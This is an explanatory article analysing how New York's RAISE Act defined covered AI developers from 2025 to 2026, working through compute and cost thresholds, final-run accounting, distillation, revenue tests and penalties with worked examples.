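# How New York's RAISE Act changed its definition of a covered AI developer, 2025 to 2026

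## What the Act regulates and how its definitions work

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that requires large developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models to publish a written plan for managing the gravest risks from those models, and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These risks are mass casualties (a hundred or more people in the 2025 texts, more than fifty in the 2026 text) or damage of about a billion dollars, for example from a weapon that a model helped someone build. Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill in the State Senate and Alex Bores in the State Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewritten version in March 2026. The rewritten version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

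The Act's duties apply only to a "large developer" in the 2025 texts and to a "frontier developer" or "large frontier developer" in the 2026 text. A company that makes or sells AI but falls outside those definitions has no duties under the Act, however its models behave. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version Hochul signed in December, allowed a civil penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, cut that maximum to $1 million. The definitions that determine which companies face these penalties take up about a page, and they differ at least slightly in every version of the text.

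### Compute, cost and distillation

The definitions rely on quantities rather than judgments of how dangerous a model is. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and every version of the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Compute cost is the developer's estimate of what the computing used in training would cost at average US cloud prices when training began. Knowledge distillation means training a smaller model on a larger model, or on the larger model's outputs, to give it similar capabilities.

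The 10^26 figure predates New York's Act. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it as a reporting threshold for general-purpose models, and SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used it. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25, above which it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI written soon after the California veto, explains why legislators like compute thresholds. Capabilities tend to rise with training compute, which is fairly easy to measure and verify, and developers can estimate it before a training run to learn whether the law will apply. The drawback is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given capability with fewer operations,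 and a fixed threshold begins to miss models that its drafters would have wanted to cover.

The 2025 texts added a cost condition to the compute threshold, so a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute. Because a model must meet both conditions, the added one can only narrow the class of covered models, and how much it does so depends on the price of computing. The two thresholds coincide at one dollar per 10^18 operations. Above that price, any model that passes the compute threshold also passes the cost threshold, so the cost condition excludes nothing. Below that price, it excludes some models that pass the compute threshold. At half the price, for example, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the compute threshold, and the model would still not count as a frontier model.

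*Legal Considerations* makes the same point about the final version of SB 1047, which had the same two thresholds. At the time, training a model with more than 10^26 operations cost over $100 million, so adding the cost condition made no immediate difference. But computing has grown much cheaper over the decades, and according to the paper, models trained on far more than 10^26 operations might one day cost less than $100 million to train.

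A distilled model may take far fewer operations to train than the model it learned from, so a compute threshold alone will often fail to cover it. The 2025 texts addressed this by naming distilled models separately, but the 2026 text has no such provision.

### The model test and the developer test

Every version of the Act applies two tests in sequence. The model test determines whether an AI model is a "frontier model". The developer test then determines whether the person who trained it owes duties, and which ones. "Person" covers individuals, companies and all other organizations except government bodies.

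The developer test depends on the model test. In the 2025 texts, a large developer must have spent over $100 million in compute costs on training frontier models, and spending on other models does not count. If a company had spent $300 million on ten models, each trained with slightly under 10^26 operations and none distilled from a frontier model, none of that spending would count toward the threshold. Any narrowing of the model test therefore removes developers as well as models from the Act's coverage, even if the legislature leaves the developer test unchanged.

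The two tests can also change in opposite directions, as they did in 2026. Suppose two companies have each trained one general-purpose model using slightly more than 10^26 operations. Company A's model cost $150 million in compute, and its annual revenue is $20 million. Company B trained its model later, on cheaper compute, for $60 million, and its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is $2 billion.

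Under the text that Hochul signed in December 2025, company A is a large developer subject to every duty in the Act, while company B has no duties because it has not trained a frontier model. The 2026 definitions, codified in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), don't use cost to decide what counts as a frontier model, so both companies' models qualify. Both companies are therefore frontier developers, but only company B has more than $500 million in revenue, which makes it a large frontier developer. Company A must publish a short report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Company B has these duties and others, including publishing a safety framework and filing a disclosure statement with the state. In the text the New York State Senate printed, the attorney general's civil penalties also apply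 only to large frontier developers.

Short accounts of the 2026 amendment often describe only one of the two steps. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the amendment narrows the class of developers with additional obligations by replacing a compute-based definition with a revenue-based one. That describes the developer test. It matches what happened to company A, which dropped to the lighter duties, but not to company B, which went from no duties to the full set because the model test no longer has a cost condition.

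The changes between the two versions matter for companies with large training budgets but small revenue, or the reverse, and for models near a threshold. They seem to make little difference for a company with very large training budgets and revenue, since it meets either developer test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an analysis by a government-relations firm, concluded that both versions cover the most advanced developers.

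### Lettered prints, delivery and chapter amendments

New York legislators commonly introduce the same bill in both houses. Bores introduced A6453 in the Assembly on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes introduced S6953 in the Senate on 27 March. Under a Senate rule set out in the New York State Senate's *Printing* (2014), a bill gains a letter after its number each time it is amended and reprinted, starting with A. The Assembly does the same, but the two houses can reach the same letter on different dates. According to Open States, a legislative tracker, the Assembly printed its A version on 16 May and the Senate printed its own on 3 June. Both B versions followed on 9 June. On 12 June both houses passed S6953-B, which the Assembly had substituted for its own bill.

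After a bill passes both houses, it may wait months before the legislature delivers it to the governor. *The Bill Passed*, by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, explains that by informal agreement the governor calls up bills in batches when ready to act on them, and the most contentious tend to come last. Once the legislature delivers a bill, the governor normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it; otherwise it becomes law. The Senate delivered the RAISE Act on 9 December 2025, which gave Hochul until 20 December, and she signed it on the 19th.

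The governor signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would later change it through a chapter amendment. This is a law that alters a bill the governor has already signed, on terms agreed before the signing. (The name comes from New York's practice of numbering each year's laws as chapters.) Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) gives a hypothetical example. The legislature passes a bill to lower a campaign contribution limit from $18,000 to $2,000, and the governor agrees to sign it only if the legislature promises to raise the new limit to $12,000 later. The limit is then $2,000 until the governor signs the second bill. Both houses must consent to the agreement, which is negotiated privately and isn't legally binding. Still, Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had stopped or vetoed.

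The procedure allows anything from a corrected cross-reference to a new law. In her approval message, Hochul referred to "certain clarifications", as quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). The amending bill, S8828, repealed the entire article that the RAISE Act had added to the General Business Law and replaced it with a new one.

| Date | Text or event | Bill or chapter |
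|---|---|---|
| 5 and 27 March 2025 | March 2025 text: the bill as introduced in the Assembly, then in the Senate | A6453, S6953 |
| 3 June 2025 | 3 June text: first amended Senate print | S6953-A |
| 9 June 2025 | Passed text: second amended print | S6953-B |
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass the passed text | S6953-B |
| 19 December 2025 | Governor signs the passed text unchanged | Chapter 699 of the Laws of 2025 |
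| 27 March 2026 | Governor signs the chapter amendment, which contains the 2026 text | S8828 (A9449), Chapter 96 of the Laws of 2026 |
| 1 January 2027 | 2026 text takes effect | Article 44-B, General Business Law |

Sources can appear to disagree about when the RAISE Act became law because the governor signed two bills. PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* records the governor signing the first, S6953, on 19 December 2025, while Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by Governor* (2026) gives the date of the second signing, 27 March 2026. News reports from December need more careful reading. On the day of the first signing, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described incident reporting "for both big and small models". The bill signed that day made no such distinction,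 and the description fits the agreed amendment better.

The passed text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026. The legislature delivered the amendment to Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March. Read literally, the passed text was so in force for eight days, until the amendment moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. A large developer that released a frontier model during those eight days would have needed a published safety protocol under definitions that the legislature had already voted to repeal.

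### Four questions about each change

Understanding what a change in the wording did requires knowing which models and developers the text covered, from what point it covered them, and what connection to New York it required.

Whether two texts cover the same models depends on both the 10^26 threshold and which computing a developer must count toward it. The 2026 text expressly adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adjust an existing model) to the original training run, and the 2025 texts have no equivalent sentence. For developers, the measure changed from spending on training to revenue, and the exemptions changed too. All three 2025 texts exempt accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, wherever they are. The 2026 text exempts only those in New York State, along with the Empire AI consortium and a related institute.

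The Act's verbs partly determine when its duties apply. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March, placed some duties on a person who "sets out to train" a model that would make that person a large developer. The passed text covers a person who "has trained" one, and the 2026 text also covers a person who has begun training one. Several duties fall due when a developer deploys a model. Under the 2025 texts, using a model counted as deploying it, except for uses such as training and testing. The 2026 text counts only making the model available to someone else.

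The March 2025 text required no link to New York. The 3 June text, as the New York State Senate published it, confined the Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New ...", and that clause has remained in every later revision. The requirement concerns the location of the model rather than the company's offices, so a Californian developer whose model New Yorkers use meets this requirement. MultiState suggested that the clause could help the Act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state may regulate trade beyond its borders.

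## The March 2025 bill: a $100 million test for models and developers

Bores began showing AI companies drafts of the bill more than six months before he introduced it. He described the process in *The RAISE Act*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from about a month before the legislative session ended in June 2025. He sent an early version to five or six major labs, asked what they could not accept, revised it, and sent another version around December 2024.

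By January, an unpublished draft of the bill included the $100 million figure. *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, Government Technology's reprint of an MIT Technology Review report on the draft, described a covered model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost over $100 million. The report put OpenAI's GPT-4 at an estimated 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. "We're not talking about any model that exists right now," Bores told the magazine.

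### What came from California

New York started from the narrower of two definitions that California had considered for SB 1047. The final version of SB 1047 paired the same two figures, as MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) pointed out, but an earlier version had no cost condition. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The second test would have kept the bill's coverage from shrinking as training methods improved. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the California Assembly removed that test and added the $100 million condition to the compute threshold.

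Bores copied only part of SB 1047. The final version of that bill had a second category for fine-tuned versions of covered models, with its own compute and cost minimums. The New York bill's second category was for distilled models. SB 1047 would also have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million threshold. The March 2025 text created no new agency and fixed both figures in the statute, so only a new law could change them. Bores does not seem to have worried about this. In the podcast interview, he offered to replace the definition of a frontier model if industry and academics agreed on a better one, and he named the chapter amendment as a way to do it.

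### The two tests as conditions

The definitions in A6453, in the text that the New York State Senate published online, reduce to a few inequalities. S6953, which the New York State Senate printed on 27 March, has the same definitions word for word. Write C for a model's training compute and K for its compute cost. A model is a frontier model if it meets either of these conditions:

- C is greater than 10^26 operations, and K is greater than $100 million; or
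- someone produced it by knowledge distillation from a model that meets the first condition.

A person is a large developer if both of these are true:

- the person has trained at least one frontier model with K greater than $5 million; and
- K, added up over all the frontier models the person has trained, is greater than $100 million.

A developer that has trained even one model meeting the first condition for models counts as a large developer. That model's K is over $100 million, which exceeds the $5 million required by the first condition for developers. The developer's total for all frontier models includes this model, so the total is also over $100 million. The developer test could therefore exclude a developer of frontier models only if all those models were distilled, since the March text set no minimum cost for distilled models.

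Some invented cases show how this works out:

| What the developer has trained | Frontier models | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|
| One model: 2 × 10^26 operations, $150 million | One | Yes |
| Three models: 2 × 10^26 operations and $80 million each | None | No |
| One model: 8 × 10^25 operations, $150 million | None | No |
| Two distilled models: $40 million each | Two | No, the total is $80 million |
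| Three distilled models: $40 million each | Three | Yes, the total is $120 million |

The second row is the one most likely to surprise. That developer has spent $240 million on models that all pass the compute threshold, and it owes nothing under the bill, because no single model cost more than $100 million and so none of the spending counts. This is an easy point to miss. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, began by describing a large developer as a company that had spent $100 million in total on training models, with at least $5 million on one of them. Bores later took him through the definition and specified that the money had to go on frontier models. (Bores also spoke of 10^26 "parameters" in the same conversation. The bill counts operations. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and no version of the Act sets a threshold for them.)

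The derivation depends on two readings of the text, and both seem sound. The first is that "spent" refers to compute cost as the bill defines it, calculated at average cloud prices, rather than to money actually paid. The difference matters because a company that owns its chips might pay much less than cloud prices. Suppose a training run would cost $130 million at cloud prices but the company pays $70 million. The model qualifies on the $130 million figure. If "has spent" in the developer test meant money actually paid, the company would have a frontier model without being a large developer. But the test refers to money spent "in compute costs", which is the defined term. Elsewhere the bill restates the $5 million condition as having "spent five million dollars in compute costs on one frontier model", so the drafters apparently treated a model's compute cost and the amount spent in compute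 costs as the same quantity.

If two companies each paid $75 million toward a $150 million model, neither would have spent over $100 million alone. But the bill's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", and on that reading the two companies would count as one person that had spent $150 million.

### How many companies Bores had in mind

The memo accompanying the bill, as quoted by MultiState, listed four things that "labs need to do": have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as examples of developers the bill would cover. When asked on the podcast how many companies the definition would cover at that time, Bores said, "I think still single digits. Maybe we've crossed into double". He said he had chosen $100 million because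 critics of earlier bills had objected that those bills would cover startups and other smaller companies.

That estimate is hard to reconcile with his remark in January that he had no existing model in mind. If no existing model met the main test, there was also none that a company could distill from or buy, so no company was yet a large developer, however much it had spent. Several companies may have passed the threshold in the meantime, or Bores may have been counting companies that were about to. He may also have been answering Labenz's question about total training budgets, which would produce a longer list than the bill's definition. In any case, the estimate describes a small group of very well-funded companies, and nothing in the text suggests a wider one.

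### Duties without $100 million of spending

Bores told Labenz that the bill did not apply to anyone who had not spent $100 million on training compute. That accurately describes the definition, but three provisions went beyond it.

The March text covered any person who "sets out to train" a frontier model that, "if completed as planned", would make that person a large developer. Without this provision, a company training its first frontier model would have had no obligations until the model was finished. Before training began, the newcomer had to implement a written safety and security protocol, publish it with appropriate redactions, and send a copy to the attorney general. The protocol could omit the descriptions of how the developer would test the model for dangerous capabilities and misuse.

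A single model that met the main test made its developer large, so planning one such model triggered this duty. A newcomer could work out in advance whether the duty applied by multiplying the planned number of operations by the average cloud price at the start of training and checking whether the result exceeded $100 million. The duty depended on the plan, even if training turned out differently. A company that planned a $150 million run and abandoned it after spending $60 million would have needed a protocol, although it never produced a frontier model. A company that planned to spend $90 million but spent $110 million would not have needed a protocol beforehand, but would have become a large developer when training ended, assuming that the model also exceeded 10^26 operations.

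A buyer could also become a large developer without training anything. If a person transferred "full intellectual property rights" in the frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient became the large developer and took on the bill's duties from then on. An ordinary license did not have this effect, and neither did publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) while keeping the copyright. The rule stopped a developer from shedding the bill's duties by selling its model to a company that had spent nothing on training.

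The seller's status after a sale is less clear. The recipient becomes "the" large developer, which suggests that it replaces the seller. But the seller has still trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million doing so. This hardly matters for a seller with other qualifying models, because they keep it a large developer. If a company sold its only frontier model, the sensible reading is that its duties for that model passed to the buyer, but the text is inconclusive.

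The ban on retaliating against employees who report serious risks applied to large developers and also to contractors and subcontractors that assessed or managed the risk of critical harm from frontier models on a large developer's behalf. A small safety-testing firm could therefore have had an obligation under the bill without owning or training any model.

### The academic and federal exceptions

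The exemption for accredited colleges and universities applied only "to the extent that" they were engaging in academic research. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill* reported that Bores added it in response to criticism of SB 1047. On the podcast, he said that pressure from quarterly profits or rivals might tempt a company to skip its own safety plan, and that he did not see the same temptation in academic research.

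The exemption depended on the activity as well as the institution. A university would have lost it for any frontier model it trained as a commercial product, and it never covered independent nonprofit laboratories or companies founded by academics. It also applied only to the developer test. A university's model could still be a frontier model, and so could a smaller model that a company distilled from it. The exemption may have mattered little in practice, because it could only help a university that had spent, or planned to spend, over $100 million on training, and Bores thought only about ten companies had spent that much.

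R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter from trade associations and policy groups opposing the bill, objected that it exempted Empire AI, New York's university computing project. The groups asked why any models should be exempt if the models were inherently dangerous. The March text does not mention Empire AI, and could have exempted its work only to the extent that it was academic research by accredited universities. The objection still has some force, because being developed at a university does not make a dangerous model safer. Bores's argument about incentives explains why academics might need less supervision, but not why their models would carry less risk.

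The bill also made an exception for federal work. A large developer's duties to plan, publish, audit and report did not apply to a product or service to the extent that they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of the developer's contract with a federal body. The duties still applied to every other use of the same model. The 3 June text published by the New York State Senate has no such exception.

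### Fines as a share of compute cost

The March text also used compute cost to set the maximum fines. For breaches of the main safety and transparency duties, the attorney general could seek up to 5% of the total compute cost of the developer's frontier models for a first violation, and up to 15% for any later one. Pluribus News, working from a draft, described the fine as a percentage of the cost of training "the model", but the bill as introduced used the total for all the developer's frontier models. For a developer with four frontier models at $150 million each, 5% of the total is $30 million, while 5% of one model's cost is $7.5 million.

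The bill required each large developer to send the attorney general an updated cost total every year, along with its independent auditor's report. The developer's own estimate therefore determined whether its model was a frontier model, whether it was a large developer, and how much it could be fined, and a low estimate helped it on all three counts. The bill required a reasonable assessment and prohibited large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in the required documents. Those safeguards were weakest near the threshold. A company that estimated its only model's cost at $98 million would have concluded that it was not a large developer and so did not have to report a total or have an auditor check it.

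The bill required courts to disregard corporate boundaries and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would frustrate recovery of a penalty. This provision affected who paid the penalty, but it did not add affiliates' spending together to decide who was a large developer.

The R Street Institute letter objected that tying fines to compute spending and "personnel headcount" penalized the resources that AI research depends on. The formula did tie fines to compute spending, so two developers could commit the same violation and face very different maximum fines because one had trained more. But the letter misread the bill on headcount. The penalty for retaliation was up to $10,000 for each employee the company retaliated against, whatever the size of its workforce.

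The 3 June text replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat violation. These equal 5% and 15% of $200 million, so the maximums rose for developers whose frontier models had cost less than $200 million in total and fell for those whose models had cost more. For a developer with a total of $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million. (When Labenz gave $30 million as the maximum for a repeat offense, Bores agreed, although that figure is not in the March text.) With the percentages gone, the drafters also removed the requirement that developers report their compute costs to the state each year, although cost still decided which models and developers the bill covered.

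## The June 2025 amendments: what counted as cost, and when duties began

The Senate amended the bill on 3 and 9 June 2025, in the ten days before it passed. The amendments kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million but reworded the text around them, changing how a developer calculated its costs and when its duties began.

| Provision | March 2025 text | 3 June text | Passed text (9 June) | Effect on coverage |
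|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices behind compute cost | Average market prices | Average published market prices | As on 3 June | Slightly wider |
| Training behind compute cost | "Training a model" | As in March | "The final training run" | Narrower |
| Duty before a first frontier model | Write a protocol, publish it, send it to the state | Write it and send it to the state | None | Narrower |
| Uses that don't count as deployment | Those "reasonably necessary" for training, testing or legal compliance | Any use for those purposes | As on 3 June | Slightly narrower |
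| Link to New York | None | Model developed, deployed or operating there | As on 3 June | Narrower, but with little effect |
| Conflicting federal contracts | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Wider |
| Maximum fines | 5% and 15% of compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | Same maximums, scaled to severity | Neutral |

### Published prices

The March text valued computing at "average market prices". A lab that had negotiated a large discount could have argued that the average should include discounts like its own. In the 3 June print, the New York State Senate added the word "published", which suggests the prices that cloud companies advertise.

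A lab that rented chips at a private rate of $2 an hour would have to count them at the average published rate, say $3. The change could extend the act to a few models just below the cost threshold. It also made the cost estimate easier for the attorney general to check.

*RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the passed text by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), called the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope". It is fairly clear, but it is not generous to a company that pays less than advertised prices, because those prices overstate what the company spends. The developer still had some room for judgment, because the text did not specify which chips, providers or contract lengths to average. The research group Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that an Nvidia H100, a common training chip, costs $1.50 to $3 an hour, so the same run costs twice as much at the top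 of that range as at the bottom.

### From "training a model" to "the final training run"

Six days later the drafters made a larger change to the same definition. The passed text, published by the New York State Senate, limits compute cost to computing used in "the final training run of a model". The Act does not define that phrase. Epoch AI uses it for the run that produced the released version of a model, excluding the experimental runs that prepare for it.

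Suppose a lab spends $80 million on the final run of its only model and $200 million on the failed runs and experiments leading up to it. The final run alone uses more than 10^26 operations.

| | March and 3 June texts | Passed text |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the model | $280 million | $80 million |
| Is it a frontier model? | Yes | No |
| Spending that counts toward the developer's total | $280 million | $0 |
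| Is the lab a large developer? | Yes | No |

The total falls to zero, rather than to $80 million, because only spending on frontier models counts and the lab no longer has one. If the lab had already trained another model with a $150 million final run, it would remain a large developer under the passed text. But it would have no duty to plan, test or publish for the new model, because those duties apply only to frontier models.

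The middle column of the table depends on a broad reading of "compute used in training a model". The lab could have argued that its failed runs trained other models, which it threw away, and that its experiments trained small ones. It would have had to exclude nearly all of the $200 million this way, because the model crosses the $100 million line once a little over $20 million of that spending counts. Money spent on an attempt that crashed and had to start again seems hard to separate from the final model, though small experiments on several possible designs are easier to separate. If a court had excluded the full $200 million, the lab would have been outside the March text too, and the June amendment would only have confirmed this.

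Could a run of more than 10^26 operations cost as little as $80 million? Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI article, convert operations into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves in practice. For the first and usually largest stage of training, Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization, on chips that have a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 35% and $1.50, 10^26 operations cost about $120 million. Some developers train with less precise arithmetic, for which Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10^15. That lowers the cost to about $79 million. The example is therefore possible, but only with cheap and efficient computing.

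### How much spending the change left out

In the example, the final run accounts for 29% of the lab's spending, a higher share than Epoch AI has found at real companies. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI used press reports of documents the company had shown investors, which put spending on training and research at about $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs behind the models OpenAI released over roughly the following period cost around $500 million in total. Denain and Wu made the same comparison for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, after both disclosed their research computing costs in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

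| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are rough estimates for three companies, and much of the remaining 77% to 90%, including basic research and models the companies never released, would not have counted under the March text either. Still, based on these shares, the word "final" seems to have removed a large category of spending from the calculation.

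The change probably removed few companies. The shares work out to roughly $32 million for final runs at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai, spread over several models. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, that is too little for any of those models to have passed 10^26 operations. OpenAI released a much more expensive model, GPT-4.5, in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its final run took 40,000 to 100,000 chips and 90 to 165 days. Even the lowest figures for chips, days and price give a cost of about $130 million, so the model passes the cost test without counting experiments.

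Spending has grown since. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. If final runs took a tenth of that research and development spending, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they cost more than $400 million in six months. The amendment benefited companies close to the $100 million threshold whose exploratory work was expensive but whose final run was cheap.

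There is a reasonable case for counting the final training run but not the experiments that precede it. A company that follows the leaders can learn from their publications or their models' outputs which experiments to skip. It may then train an equally capable model with an equally large final run but spend much less overall. Counting experiments would have covered the leader but not the follower, although their models carried the same risk. The objection is that better research also makes the final run cheaper, so a lab could spend heavily on learning to train efficiently and end up outside the Act.

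### Operations and dollars on different bases

The drafters changed only the cost condition. The compute condition still required a frontier model to be "trained using" more than 10^26 operations and did not mention a final run. Read literally, the passed text counts operations across all of a model's training but costs only for the last part of it.

Let f be the share of a model's training operations that fall in the final run, and let p be the price in dollars of 10^18 operations. A model that used exactly 10^26 operations then has a compute cost of f × p × $100 million. Whenever f × p is below 1, the cost condition excludes some models that pass the compute threshold. That happens only when the price is below one dollar if all the operations are in the final run, or below two dollars if half are. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, with 35% utilization and ordinary precision, the price is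 about $1.20 to $2.40. A cost condition that excluded no models under the March text might therefore have excluded some straight away under the passed text.

The mismatch disappears if "trained using" means only the run that produced the model. The drafters may have meant this, but they rewrote only one half of the test, and courts tend to assume that a difference in wording is deliberate. Like the cost condition itself, the mismatch can only narrow coverage.

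A smaller oddity is that the passed text still uses prices from "the start of training such model", not from the start of the final run. If a lab made its first serious attempt a year before the successful one, and prices fell in between, it could argue for either date.

### Does reinforcement learning belong to the final run?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, a stage called pre-training. Post-training then adjusts the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Post-training was growing quickly when New York wrote "the final training run" into its bill. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy staff from Google DeepMind in 2025, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the European Union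 drafted its AI Act. The compute used to train models to reason had since grown about tenfold every three to five months, and the article said it could soon make up most of the total. By January 2026, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, described the labs as "laser focused" on scaling this kind of training.

Whether reinforcement learning counts as part of the final training run can determine whether a model is a frontier model. For example, a model's pre-training might take 9 × 10^25 operations and cost $70 million, and its reinforcement learning might take 2 × 10^25 operations and cost $45 million. If both stages count, the model used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and cost $115 million, which makes it a frontier model, but it isn't one if only the $70 million pre-training stage counts. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because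 it uses chips less efficiently. If chip utilization is 30% in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning, each operation costs three times as much in the second stage. Excluding that stage therefore reduces the counted cost by a larger percentage than it reduces the counted operations.

The cost of reinforcement learning seems to count. Epoch AI's researchers include pre-training and post-training when they estimate the cost of a final run. The bill also defines model weights as numbers "adjusted through training", and reinforcement learning adjusts them. The strongest argument against this reading is that the bill uses the singular "run", and engineers often treat pre-training and reinforcement learning as separate runs. But if they are separate, reinforcement learning is the final run, and the cost of pre-training is excluded instead. Hardly any model would then have cost $100 million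 when the bill passed, which can't be what the legislature wanted. The 2026 text avoids the problem by expressly including the later stages in the compute count.

Other computing is harder to classify. A developer may pay to generate artificial training text with one model, or to train a separate model that grades answers during reinforcement learning. Both improve the final product. The March phrase, "compute used in training a model", could have covered them, but "the final training run" describes them poorly.

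### When the duties began

The 3 June print kept the March text's requirement that a developer write a safety protocol before training its first frontier model. The developer no longer had to publish the protocol, only send a redacted copy to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The 9 June print removed the requirement to write a protocol before training a first frontier model.

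This provision had always applied only to a person "who is not a large developer". Under all three texts, an existing large developer could begin its next model without a new filing, so the deletion affected only a company's first qualifying model. Mowshowitz, relying on Epoch AI's data, thought xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only existing model above 10^26 operations. If he was right, most of the leading labs were not yet large developers in June 2025, so the deletion could affect them too, though several had time to cross that threshold before the law could take effect.

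New York mainly gave up a security plan. The protocol for newcomers could omit the testing procedures, but it had to describe how the company would protect its models from theft and misuse. Thieves can copy a model's weights during training as well as after release. On the same day, the drafters removed "creation" from the list of developer activities that could cause a critical harm, leaving use, storage and release.

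Under the passed text, a new developer had no duties until it had finished training a frontier model, and it needed a protocol only before deploying that model. Deployment included a developer's own use, so a company that used its new model to write its own billing software would have deployed it. Mowshowitz read the term more narrowly, as giving outsiders access.

Some readers also missed the deletion. One commenter on Mowshowitz's article wrote that companies setting out to train a frontier model needed a protocol, then noticed that a newer version of the bill existed. The older version was easier to find on the Senate's website.

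On 9 June, the drafters deleted the section on employees, including its ban on retaliation, so the Act no longer covered contractors that assessed risks for a large developer. They also deleted the requirement that large developers have an annual independent audit, which did not change who counted as a large developer. A company that had not trained a frontier model could now come under the Act only by buying one outright.

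### The New York connection and the fixed fines

Under the clause added on 3 June, a frontier model had to be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A lab with no customers in the state might still meet the test if some of its researchers worked in Manhattan. A lab that published its model's weights could hardly avoid meeting it, because anyone in New York could then run the model. Avoiding the test would have required a developer to keep its staff, servers and users out of the state, which a company selling nationwide would have little reason to attempt.

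While both were in the bill, the clause was hard to apply together with the duty that came before training. A model that a company planned to train in Texas was not yet developed, deployed or operating anywhere. Read literally, the 3 June text would have required a protocol before training only if some of the development was to happen in New York.

The clause also raises the question of which models count toward the developer's $100 million total. Suppose a lab keeps a $150 million model entirely outside New York and offers New Yorkers a distilled version that cost $20 million. If the large model's cost counts, the lab is a large developer and owes duties for the small one. If the Act does not "apply" to the large model, only the $20 million counts and the lab is not a large developer. The first reading seems better because the clause limits which models the Act regulates and does not change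 the definitions, but the text doesn't settle the question.

The fixed fines did not change which developers were covered, but they solved a problem with the March percentages. In the version printed by the New York State Senate, those percentages applied to compute cost "as reported by the large developer", so a court would have had no agreed base for the fine if a developer never reported a figure. On 9 June the drafters kept the fixed maximums, tied each penalty to the severity of the violation, and dropped the rule that could make affiliated companies pay.

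Those amounts have since become small compared with what the largest labs spend. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, it spends $10 million in a little over two hours. Because the amounts were fixed, a low cost estimate no longer helped a developer well above the $100 million line, though it still helped one just above it.

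## Distilled models: from no cost floor to $5 million

A distilled model gets much of its ability from the training of a larger one, so it is more capable than the computation and cost of its own training suggest. Without a rule for distillation, a company could spend $150 million on a model, distill it for $6 million, and have no duties under the act for the second model. A competitor that distilled the first model instead would have no duties under the act. In March 2025, MultiState gave OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples of the cheaper models that developers often make this way.

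All three 2025 texts therefore covered distilled models in a separate part of the model test. *NY state has a new frontier model bill quick takes*, a post from the day Bores introduced the bill, called this the biggest difference from earlier SB 1047-style bills.

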